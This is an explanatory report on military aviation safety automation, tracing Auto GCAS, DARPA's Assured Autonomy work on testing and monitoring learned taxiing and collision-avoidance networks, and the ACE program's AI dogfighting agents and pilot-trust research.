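In 2003 the Air Force sent Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review AFRL's program. He found that the accident study he was given "did not have denominators". It counted crashes but not hours flown, so nobody could use it to calculate accident rates. Mapes rechecked the mishap reports and added the flying hours. The new data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

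Mapes's figures reached an organization with a reason to use them. According to Kucinski's *F-35 and F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance Software Team Takes Collier Trophy*, the Pentagon wanted to cut accidents by up to 75 percent, and its Defense Safety Oversight Council joined with AFRL to work on the problem. Airman Magazine's *F-16 Fighting Falcons* lists the Pentagon's office for personnel and readiness among the partners. For these offices, preventing crashes was the goal itself. NLR dates the renewed project to 2004, and Air Force Magazine dates serious work on an operational version to early 2007. Persistence also mattered, and the director of NASA's flight research center said that the program would not have existed without Skoog.

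In 2009 Air Combat Command, which manages the Air Force's fighters, told FlightGlobal that Auto GCAS had been shelved. Two months later it turned out that the command was wrong and that the Air Force had approved the money to install it. FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* attributes the decision mainly to the savings from losing fewer aircraft. AFRL passed its work to the F-16, F-22 and F-35 program offices in 2010, and the first operational F-16s received the system in September 2014. Two more F-16 pilots died in ground collisions before the end of that year. A pilot whom Auto GCAS saved at about the same time had known both men and wrote that the system might have prevented their deaths.

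The F-35 got it sooner than planned. Lockheed Martin (2019) announced its integration in July 2019, about seven years ahead of the original date.

Later F-16s need only a software update to run Auto GCAS. Older ones have analog flight computers with no software to modify, so AFRL developed a version that adds digital processor cards. Taiwan is still waiting for this hardware. Its defense ministry approved Auto GCAS for its older F-16s in 2019, but completion has slipped from 2026 to 2028, according to the Liberty Times article *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). After one of the jets crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster work. Israel has only now signed a contract, worth tens of millions of dollars, to equip its F-16s, as Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on December 2, 2026.

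### Thirteen pilots and twelve jets

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest published count. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the counts probably differ because the pages were last updated at different times, and the current total may be higher. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. It has already saved more lives than expected and is close to 14 aircraft.

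The best-known save happened over Arizona in May 2016. A student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when Auto GCAS took over. The jet leveled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had saved the jet until they watched the cockpit recording.

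Counting a save therefore depends on someone's judgment that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is usually sound with under a second left. A fall in the fleet's accident rate, the test Burns applied to the earlier warning systems, would be stronger evidence, but the published counts do not include one.

Auto GCAS is at stage 5, running in a fielded system, on both the F-16 and the F-35. Its successor from the same laboratory, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), has not got that far. Auto ICAS also prevents fighters from hitting each other. According to AFRL, the Pentagon projected that by 2040 it would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion on the F-16 and F-35. The system needs aircraft to exchange data in flight, which the test version did through pods that F-16s often carry in training. The lack of an operational data link kept it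 from transitioning. Adoption required more than a software update, and a strong safety record and a favorable cost estimate were evidently not enough to secure it.

### Putting a learned pilot under the monitor

Auto GCAS consists of a map, a model of how the jet flies and one fixed maneuver. It is relevant to AI because nobody can verify the human pilot, and a neural network could replace the pilot without changing the rule that switches control to the maneuver. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program developed monitors for learning-enabled components, and the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents have flown, has its own safety limits. ASTM, a standards organization, has published a standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft.

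But preventing ground collisions suits this method unusually well. The ground is mapped, the jet's motion is predictable over a few seconds, and climbing is nearly always safe. When a detector mistakes a tractor for a tank, there is no comparable measurement to monitor. The monitor in the fog example can measure visibility, but its backup is poor because switching the detector off leaves the unit without the tool it relies on to find the enemy.

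A monitor also protects only against the danger engineers built it to prevent. Auto GCAS would not stop an AI pilot from attacking the wrong target at a safe altitude. It also would not make a badly trained AI pilot useful. A human rarely comes within a second of hitting the ground, but a badly trained agent might do so on every pass, and the jet would spend the mission recovering.

The Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin are working on software that uses AI to help fighters avoid surface-to-air missiles. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares it to Auto GCAS. Both are meant to save an aircraft from imminent destruction. But if the AI chooses the escape maneuver, it will do the job that the simplest and most thoroughly tested part of Auto GCAS does, and the engineers will need another way to show that the maneuver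 is safe.

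## Assured Autonomy: safety evidence for vehicles that learn

Engineers could trust Auto GCAS's recovery maneuver because they had tested it for years and it never changed. That kind of trust is harder to build in a component that learned its behavior from data and may behave differently each time someone retrains it. DARPA calls such parts learning-enabled components, and in August 2017 it presented Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles that contain them, which it planned to run for 48 months from 2018. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the program cost $15.7 million in fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020. DARPA funded it from the applied research budget, so it began a step closer to use than GARD, which was basic research.

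In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing that introduced the program to bidders, program manager Neema (2017) cites a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing of self-driving cars would require 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Retraining the car's network would change the system being tested, so some of those miles would no longer count as evidence.

### An assurance case that changes during operation

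An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) uses a limit of 2 meters from the runway centerline for an aircraft taxiing by itself. The main claim might be that the aircraft stays within that limit. This depends on narrower claims that the network judges the aircraft's position accurately and that the steering responds correctly to an accurate position. Engineers support each narrower claim with tests, simulations or proofs. If a test later turns out to be flawed, they can trace which claims relied on it.

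Engineers normally complete the safety case before delivery, on the assumption that the system will stay as they tested it. The program's goal was continual assurance, which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as provisional assurance at design time that is then monitored and updated during operation, as the system and its surroundings change.

The idea depends on what Neema called conditional evidence. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) gives road friction as an example. Engineers can prove that a vehicle will not skid off the road, but only if the tires grip well enough, so a monitor has to check the grip while the vehicle is moving. On ice the proof no longer applies and the assurance case loses that piece of evidence. The vehicle then has to slow down unless there is other evidence that it can safely keep driving. The fog study's result, that the detector misses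 few vehicles above a certain visibility, would also be conditional evidence, and a visibility monitor would determine when it applied.

DARPA divided the work into design and verification tools, monitors, methods for evaluating an assurance case during operation, and vehicles for testing all three. Teams that supplied vehicles could not win contracts for the other work, and the vehicles had to be unclassified.

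Neema also suggested illustrative targets. By the last phase, monitors would use less than 10 percent of a system's computing resources, an assurance case would handle 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence, and physical trials would fall by a factor of 1,000, from the usual 10,000–100,000 to 10–100. Even 100 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from simulation and proof. DARPA's account of the first demonstrations does not report progress toward these targets.

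### Searching for conditions that defeat the network

Boeing supplied TaxiNet, an experimental system that taxis an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centerline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

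*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. The researchers used VerifAI, a University of California, Berkeley toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system breaks its requirements. In most tests the aircraft started away from the centerline, so they relaxed the requirement to give it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 meters of the line. It then had to stay within that distance until the run ended at 30 seconds.

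VerifAI gives each run a score, called its robustness, that shows how narrowly the system passed or failed. For this requirement the standard definition is

$$\rho = \max_{0 \le s \le 10} \ \min_{s \le t \le 30} \big(1.5 - |c(t)|\big)$$

where c(t) is the distance from the centerline in meters at time t. For each moment s in the first 10 seconds, the software finds the largest distance from then on, and it keeps the result for the most favorable s. Suppose the aircraft starts 6 meters off, is 1 meter from the line after 10 seconds and later drifts out to 1.2 meters. Its score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, a pass. If it drifted out to 2 meters, the score would be −0.5, a failure. A search program can follow falling scores toward worse conditions, which it could not do with a plain pass or fail.

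The Berkeley researchers varied the time of day (from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m.), the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the centerline and point up to 30 degrees away from it, but always had enough time to return to it. Boeing did not tell them which images it had used for training, so they had to find the gaps themselves.

TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1 percent. These rates don't represent ordinary trips, since few pilots would hand over an aircraft pointing 30 degrees off course. When the researchers repeated the failed tests with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the steering did not cause the failures.

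Plotting the scores against each condition showed that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway about 1,450 meters along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. Typical scores there were around −30, which means the aircraft ended up more than 30 meters from the line.

The third weakness was that TaxiNet performed poorly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was easy to see, and better under heavy cloud. The researchers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture soon after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the test with shadows turned off in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. This finding is more useful than a failure rate because it shows an engineer what to change. A test team that flew only in the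 morning could easily have missed the fault.

### What retraining fixed

The researchers then trained new versions of the network on images from their own random scenes, using the same number of images as Boeing had.

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original training images | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
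| Random scenes with extra images from trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining made performance steady throughout the day, but the crossing runway remained a problem. The version with extra images rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several meters from the line, and it did worse than the other new versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, researchers further trained the version that had scored 82 percent on additional images of the crossing, and its score fell to 73 percent. Because a repair can damage something that used to work, engineers have to repeat the whole test after each one.

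The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the researchers drew the new training images and the test runs from the same set of scenes. They did not test the network at another airport or with a real camera. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining failure rate of 14 percent "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system and describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. Their result is a procedure for finding and explaining faults. Anyone writing the assurance case for this network would have had to report that its main claim was false.

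### A monitor around a badly trained network

Collins Aerospace, a large supplier of aircraft electronics, worked on the same taxiing problem with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. This team assumed the network might be faulty and tried to keep the aircraft safe anyway.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why the usual rules for aviation software do not suit neural networks. A manufacturer has to show that the software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Testers look for unintended behavior partly by checking that their tests run every piece of the code. But a few images can run all of a neural network's code without revealing what it will do with the next image.

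The team used run-time assurance, the design behind Auto GCAS, with the network in the pilot's place. Several monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline by different means:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Tracks position from satellite velocity data | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional image processing | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
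| Inertial | Tracks position from measured acceleration | When both of the others are unavailable |

A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate, and a second program uses that estimate to let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs meet those specifications. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, so that the aircraft can resume after a temporary problem.

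Slowing down shortens the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Suppose the aircraft is 1 meter from the centerline and heading away at 5 degrees, with brakes that slow it by 2 meters per second every second. At 10 meters per second, it needs 25 meters to stop and ends up 3.2 meters from the line. At half that speed, it needs about 6 meters and ends up 1.5 meters from the line. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on a runway that other aircraft may need.

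For the demonstration, Collins deliberately introduced a defect by training one network only on morning images and running it at 4 p.m., then training another only on afternoon images and running it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs or needless stops, or the distances from the line, so the demonstration shows that the design can catch this kind of fault but not how reliably.

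If GPS is accurate enough to supervise the network, it may also be accurate enough to steer the vehicle without it. The network is most valuable when GPS fails, but its supervision then depends on conventional vision software or on inertial estimates that become less accurate over time. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself.

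Boeing also provided a small test aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the researchers' software detected an obstacle during a live taxi test and steered around it. When something obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

### From the runway to the air

In the second phase, Boeing posed the harder problem of avoiding another aircraft in flight. For *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary trained a network on the equivalent of three years of simulated flying. The network uses the positions and speeds of the two aircraft to plan a detour that covers the next 400 seconds and returns to the original route. It succeeded in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Most failures came when the aircraft started too close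 together.

The simulation made the network's task easier by including only one other aircraft, which never reacted, and by giving the network that aircraft's exact position. Even so, Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network failed too often to work alone and needed a monitor. Boeing demonstrated the system in 2021 on a full-size Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington.

Collins built the monitor. It predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether the network's plan and a conventional backup plan would keep them safely apart, and selects one of the two plans. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes tests with a moving storm and, again, a deliberately defective network.

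Collins and Boeing also examined the network with Marabou, a program that can check whether a statement about a network holds across a whole range of inputs. It showed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, but does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. This gave the engineers a specific fault to correct or monitor, in addition to the success rate from the 10,000 simulations.

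### Underwater and on land

Northrop Grumman provided an underwater vehicle and worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. The vehicle had to inspect equipment on the seafloor, following a set path without a map of the area. Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain covers the design, training and verification of learning-enabled components. DARPA reports that the learned software greatly reduced the mission's time and energy use and did in one mission what would typically have taken several, but it gives no figures. These are gains in capability, and the safety results are described only in general terms.

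A proof about an underwater vehicle may rest on several assumptions, each with its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) addresses how to combine the monitors' confidence into one estimate. Northrop Grumman, which supplied a vehicle, also contributed to the research by helping to develop the simulator, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center worked with HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors. HRL used its toolkit, ExACT, to identify situations in which a learned component might behave unsafely, then confirmed in simulation that it did. The researchers next installed their software on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. A learned component sorted the points from a laser scanner into ground and obstacles, and the vehicle had to follow a planned path around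 the obstacles. DARPA describes the component as mathematically verified and much better than a baseline, but doesn't specify which properties the proof covered or how much better the component performed.

This demonstration did not meet the standard for stage 3. The MRZR is a real military vehicle, but HRL's researchers used it as a testbed for their own learned software, not for a system that the Army was preparing to field. Neema said after this first phase that important work remained before any of the technologies would be ready for real-world use.

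### What the program left behind

DARPA had promised publicly available tools, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists about 25, including VerifAI, Marabou, languages for describing test scenes and writing monitors, and software for managing assurance cases. A few have little to do with assurance, such as a fast version of the game-playing program AlphaZero. The portal describes each tool but gives no release dates, so readers can't tell from the list which tools are still maintained. The National Science Foundation supports the portal's web infrastructure, but that doesn't mean that anyone is paid to maintain the tools.

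The table gives the latest use of the main outputs for which there is public evidence.

| Output | Latest known use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| VerifAI | The TaxiNet study, 2020 | 1 |
| Marabou | Collins and Boeing's check of the collision-avoidance network, reported in 2023 | 1 |
| Collins's monitors | Flight tests with Boeing, reported in 2023 | 1 |
| Vanderbilt's underwater assurance work | Test material for an academic study, 2024 | 1 |
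| HRL's ExACT toolkit | The Army demonstration, reported in 2020 | None established |

ExACT does not appear on the portal under that name, though some of its parts may. The 2024 study *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* reuses an assurance case for a small underwater vehicle that follows pipelines. It tests whether language models can draft such cases, so it uses the program's work in further research, not in a vehicle.

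Collins shows the clearest continuity. In 2023, Cofer's list of methods for trustworthy machine learning included Marabou, Vanderbilt's network verifier, run-time assurance and a way of generating new test images that also appears on the portal. Engineers at the company evidently kept using what they had learned. It is not established that Collins or Boeing has put any of this work into a product, or that Northrop Grumman or the Army center used it after the demonstrations. Because a contractor could adopt a test method internally without announcing it, the lack of known use is weaker evidence of failure than it would be for a program meant to deliver equipment.

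DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a short entry in the test office's list of projects, mentions no funding or use by testers. The most certain successor was another research program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which combines neural networks with explicit rules that engineers can check. DARPA (2022) invited proposals for it in June 2022, acknowledging that despite progress in assurance, high levels of autonomy "still remain elusive". Neema managed ANSR too, ExecutiveGov reported, and Collins joined it. The ideas also carried over, but the funding still came from DARPA.

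Boeing also continued to work on safer learned control in a separate DARPA program. In late 2025 its subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences tested software that helps an uncrewed boat hold its position beside another one. A human operator kept the boat in the safe zone 63 percent of the time without AI and 82 percent of the time with AI assistance. When the AI steered and the operator only set the goals, the boat stayed in the zone 94 percent of the time. This was again a testbed demonstration, using boats 1.5 and 5 meters long.

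### Influence on civil certification

Military programs often refer to civil aviation rules, so a change in those rules could spread the research more widely than any single contractor would. The evidence for such influence is mixed. Collins built its taxiing monitor to follow ASTM's 2017 standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, which predates the program's research. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes that standard and its 2021 revision as the first recommendations for certifying this kind of design. Whether Collins's demonstration influenced the revision is not established.

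The connection is closer in Europe. In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) completed a report on using mathematical proof to check learned components. Collins wanted EASA to accept such proofs to meet some of the agency's certification objectives. The report's example, a network that predicts how long a piece of equipment will last, did not come from DARPA's program, but the methods were of the kind Collins had used there.

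A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was then drafting AS6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. As Cofer outlined it, the standard would require developers to show that their data represent the intended operating conditions, and to show how the network handles new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the edge of its intended use. The TaxiNet study is a good example of how to collect such evidence, though the committee may not have relied on it.

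Cofer expected progress to come first where a failure would have minor effects, or where a network takes only a few numbers as input. The collision-avoidance network, with eight inputs, is close to the second kind. TaxiNet works from images instead, and Cofer did not think complex vision networks could yet meet the strictest requirements.

US regulators are still studying almost the same problem. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July 2026 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues warn that existing certification standards may be inadequate for AI. They construct safety arguments for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centerline after landing and whose failure could be catastrophic. The research is related to DARPA's program but not a product of it, although it uses public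 images from Stanford that simulate a Cessna at the same airport near Moses Lake.

The proposed system has three cameras, each with its own neural network. The network Paul and colleagues consider was trained on nearly 180,000 images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, under cloud and at night. Its error at night was still four to six times as large as in the other conditions, and darkness would affect all three cameras at once.

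## Air Combat Evolution: the AI pilot and the measurement of trust

Assured Autonomy mainly funded assurance. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) also funded a capability, AI agents that can dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range), along with research on how much pilots trust these agents and how much they should. The two strands had the same sponsor and overlapped in time, so comparing them avoids some of the differences between separate programs, but agents and trust measures still appeal to different buyers.

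At first, the program's advertised goal was trust. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes an effort to find out how well pilots would work with "loyal wingmen", drones that would soon fly beside crewed fighters. The program used dogfighting as a hard test case. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) quotes Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that seeing only the dogfight "misses the point". Gray saw the dogfight as a way to start testing AI in the air.

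### The contest in simulation

Before flying anything, DARPA held a contest to see whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and practice opponents for eight teams, which ranged from small companies to Lockheed Martin.

The laboratory's strongest practice opponent learned by self-play. A new agent fought older copies of itself, which the software rated with the system used for chess players. It picked higher-rated copies more often. Once the new agent won often enough, it joined the pool of opponents and training continued with the next version. Because the simulator ran much faster than real time, an agent could fight many battles.

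In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The agent's main strength was accurate head-on gunfire as the two aircraft first passed each other. The pilot survived those first passes only in the last fight.

The simulator gave the agents perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides, and the human pilot wore a virtual reality headset and felt no g-forces. The result is good evidence that a learned agent can maneuver and aim when its data are perfect, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform in combat.

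### Twenty-one flights

The program's real aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School uses to test different flight controls. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. AFRL counts 12 test flights between December 1 and 16, shared by agents from ACE and the laboratory's own program. ACE had made 21 flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

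Over the 21 flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes one such change. Pilots found that the agent closed too fast for a gun shot and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and its next flights were safer and more precise. Such quick repairs improve capability, but they complicate the safety evidence because the flights did not all test the same version of the software.

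In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air. The AI agent began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to attacks, and finally flew nose to nose with the other jet. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, just over a second from collision if that was their closing speed.

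The Pentagon did not disclose who won. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that December that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", though he may also have meant simulations. The test's structure helped the agents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that in 2024 flights against crewed fighters, human operators locked onto the target while the agent flew. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A did not yet work with real sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

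### How an unproven agent got permission to fly

A safety system that engineers had proven in the late 1990s made it safe to let an AI agent fly the X-62A. The system is a form of run-time assurance, the design behind Auto GCAS. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the jet's computers for machine learning in 2022 but did not change the safety trips. Gray said that every AI flight therefore counted as "low risk", no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

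*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) sets out the reasoning in a flowchart. A test team first asks whether physics can predict everything the system will do. For a learned agent it can't, so the team asks whether anything physically limits what the system can do. If nothing does, the team has to redesign the system or the test. Otherwise, the flight can go ahead despite the agent's unpredictability, and the team calculates the risk from how tight the limits are. On the X-62A, the safety trips set those limits, so permission to fly required very little evidence about the agent.

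The team added rules specific to dogfighting. In Shield AI's tests, a fight ended if a jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Before a live flight, the company expected an agent to win more than 90 percent of the simulated fights it started with the advantage and die in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. The agent also had to run on real aircraft hardware on the ground. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon as saying that the team developed ways to train and test agents for compliance with flight limits, training rules and clear lines of fire "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that the team tested the agents' behavior without being able to prove they would comply.

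Two pilots sat in the X-62A, and neither had to take over during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it would be more informative to know how often the automatic trips disconnected the agent, since a pilot has no reason to reach for the switch after that happens. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA appears to have published this figure. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with unchanged software, the true failure rate could still be as high as one flight in seven.

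Safety trips also have a cost, since each one interrupts whatever the agent was doing. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* argues that they can be too restrictive for aircraft that must maneuver near their limits. Its alternative mixes two commands:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{b}}$$

As in the switching rule for Auto GCAS, u_des is the pilot's or agent's command, u_b the backup's, and u_act the one that reaches the jet. The software raises λ from 0 toward 1 as the jet gets closer to a limit. At λ = 0.25, three quarters of the pilot's command still gets through. In fourteen scenarios over five flights of the X-62A, the software kept the jet within limits on g-forces, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. But a human flew all fourteen scenarios, so the flights do not show how well the method handles a learned agent.

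### What it means to trust an agent correctly

ACE gave the trust research to a separate team led by SoarTech, a company that makes interfaces between people and autonomous systems, with partners including Collins Aerospace and the University of Iowa. The team studied a situation in which an agent flies the jet through a dogfight while the pilot does other work and can take over at any moment. A pilot who trusts the agent too little keeps watching it and gets no other work done, while one who trusts it too much may notice trouble too late.

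Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech presentation, borrows a definition that needs three probabilities:

$$\text{over-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}} \qquad \text{under-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

P_auto is the agent's real chance of succeeding at the task, P_man is the pilot's own chance, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of P_auto. Three invented cases show how the definition works:

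| Agent's real chance | Pilot's own chance | Pilot's estimate of the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 80% | Over-trust: the pilot leaves a worse flyer in control |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | Under-trust: the pilot takes over from a better one |
| 80% | 70% | 95% | Neither: the estimate is wrong but the decision is right |

Under this definition, a mistake counts only if it changes who should be flying. The pilot in the last row greatly overestimates the agent, and would get into trouble as soon as the agent met a situation it handled less well.

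### Measuring it in the cockpit

Researchers can't keep asking a pilot for a probability during a dogfight, so SoarTech estimated trust from physiology and behavior. Sensors recorded heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and the team noted when pilots took over from the agent and how much attention they gave to their other tasks. Javorsek describes the same approach, in which the pilot does a mission commander's job during a partly automated dogfight and a tracker in the helmet records where the pilot looks. For the long term, he proposed counting flight hours per disengagement, as developers of self-driving cars count miles per disengagement.

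All of these signs are ambiguous. A pilot's heart may race because of a hard turn, and a pilot may watch the agent out of curiosity. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), an Iowa master's thesis, addresses part of this problem by studying how workload changes with the phase of a maneuver, including the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. Researchers need that baseline before they can attribute a rise in workload to distrust.

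SoarTech also built a display to correct misplaced trust. In a virtual reality cockpit, it showed pilots the agent's assessment of whether the fight was going well or badly, warned of sharp turns ahead, and gave an estimate such as a 75 percent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted it only when the agent was on the defensive. The turn warning was not fully working when they tried it. The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to show updates slowly enough for people to follow.

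The estimate of winning was the hardest part to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable. This is a serious obstacle because the estimate stands in for P_auto, and without P_auto nobody can tell over-trust from justified trust. The researchers could observe a good deal about the pilot, but they relied on the agents' developers for information about the agents, and they got less for some agents than for others. Measuring trust properly therefore requires the evidence of reliability that assurance researchers were still trying to produce.

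In the latest study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust during combat maneuvers in real aircraft. The pilots worked on combat tasks other than flying, with and without a system that guided their attention. With the system, their performance and trust went up and their workload went down.

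The gains in performance and workload are valuable in themselves. Whether the extra trust is good depends on the agent, and the experimenters only simulated an agent in control of the aircraft. The experiment therefore shows that a display can influence trust, but it can't show that pilots' trust came closer to the level a real learned agent warrants.

### From the dogfight to the uncrewed wingman

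Kendall has said that ACE's success helped him decide to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen. In May 2024 Kendall, who decided what the service bought, also rode in the X-62A while an agent fought a crewed F-16.

The research reached the market mainly through Shield AI. The company was not one of the eight teams in the 2020 contest, but it bought the winner, Heron Systems, in 2021 and later supplied agents for the X-62A. Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract for the wingman program on June 17, 2026. By then its autonomy software, Hivemind, was already flying on a prototype built by Anduril. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November Hivemind flew several wingmen in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range, both for the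 first time.

The Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies are in a pool that can compete for work over six years, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) received funded production options. Lockheed Martin, another ACE participant, is in the pool but did not receive a funded option. Collins's known work on ACE was trust research, but nothing public indicates that its wingman software uses that research.

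The Air Force plans to keep one or two of the three competitors after six months and choose a main supplier in summer 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. If the six months started with the announcement, they end in mid-December 2026. The service wants at least 150 wingmen by the end of the decade, at less than about $30 million each, and eventually around 1,000.

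It is hard to tell how much of ACE is left in Hivemind. Shield AI says the methods it used on the X-62A now shape its other products, including software that coordinates several aircraft. An agent trained for a one-on-one gunfight would be of limited use in that role. From ACE, the wingman program probably got a team of engineers, their way of training agents, and the reputation they earned from the dogfights.

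The test aircraft also has new sponsors. The Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office, is paying for an upgrade that will let the X-62A use advanced radar and other sensors, Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*. In tests this year, an agent used a live infrared sensor to find its target, which the earlier agents could not do. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights.

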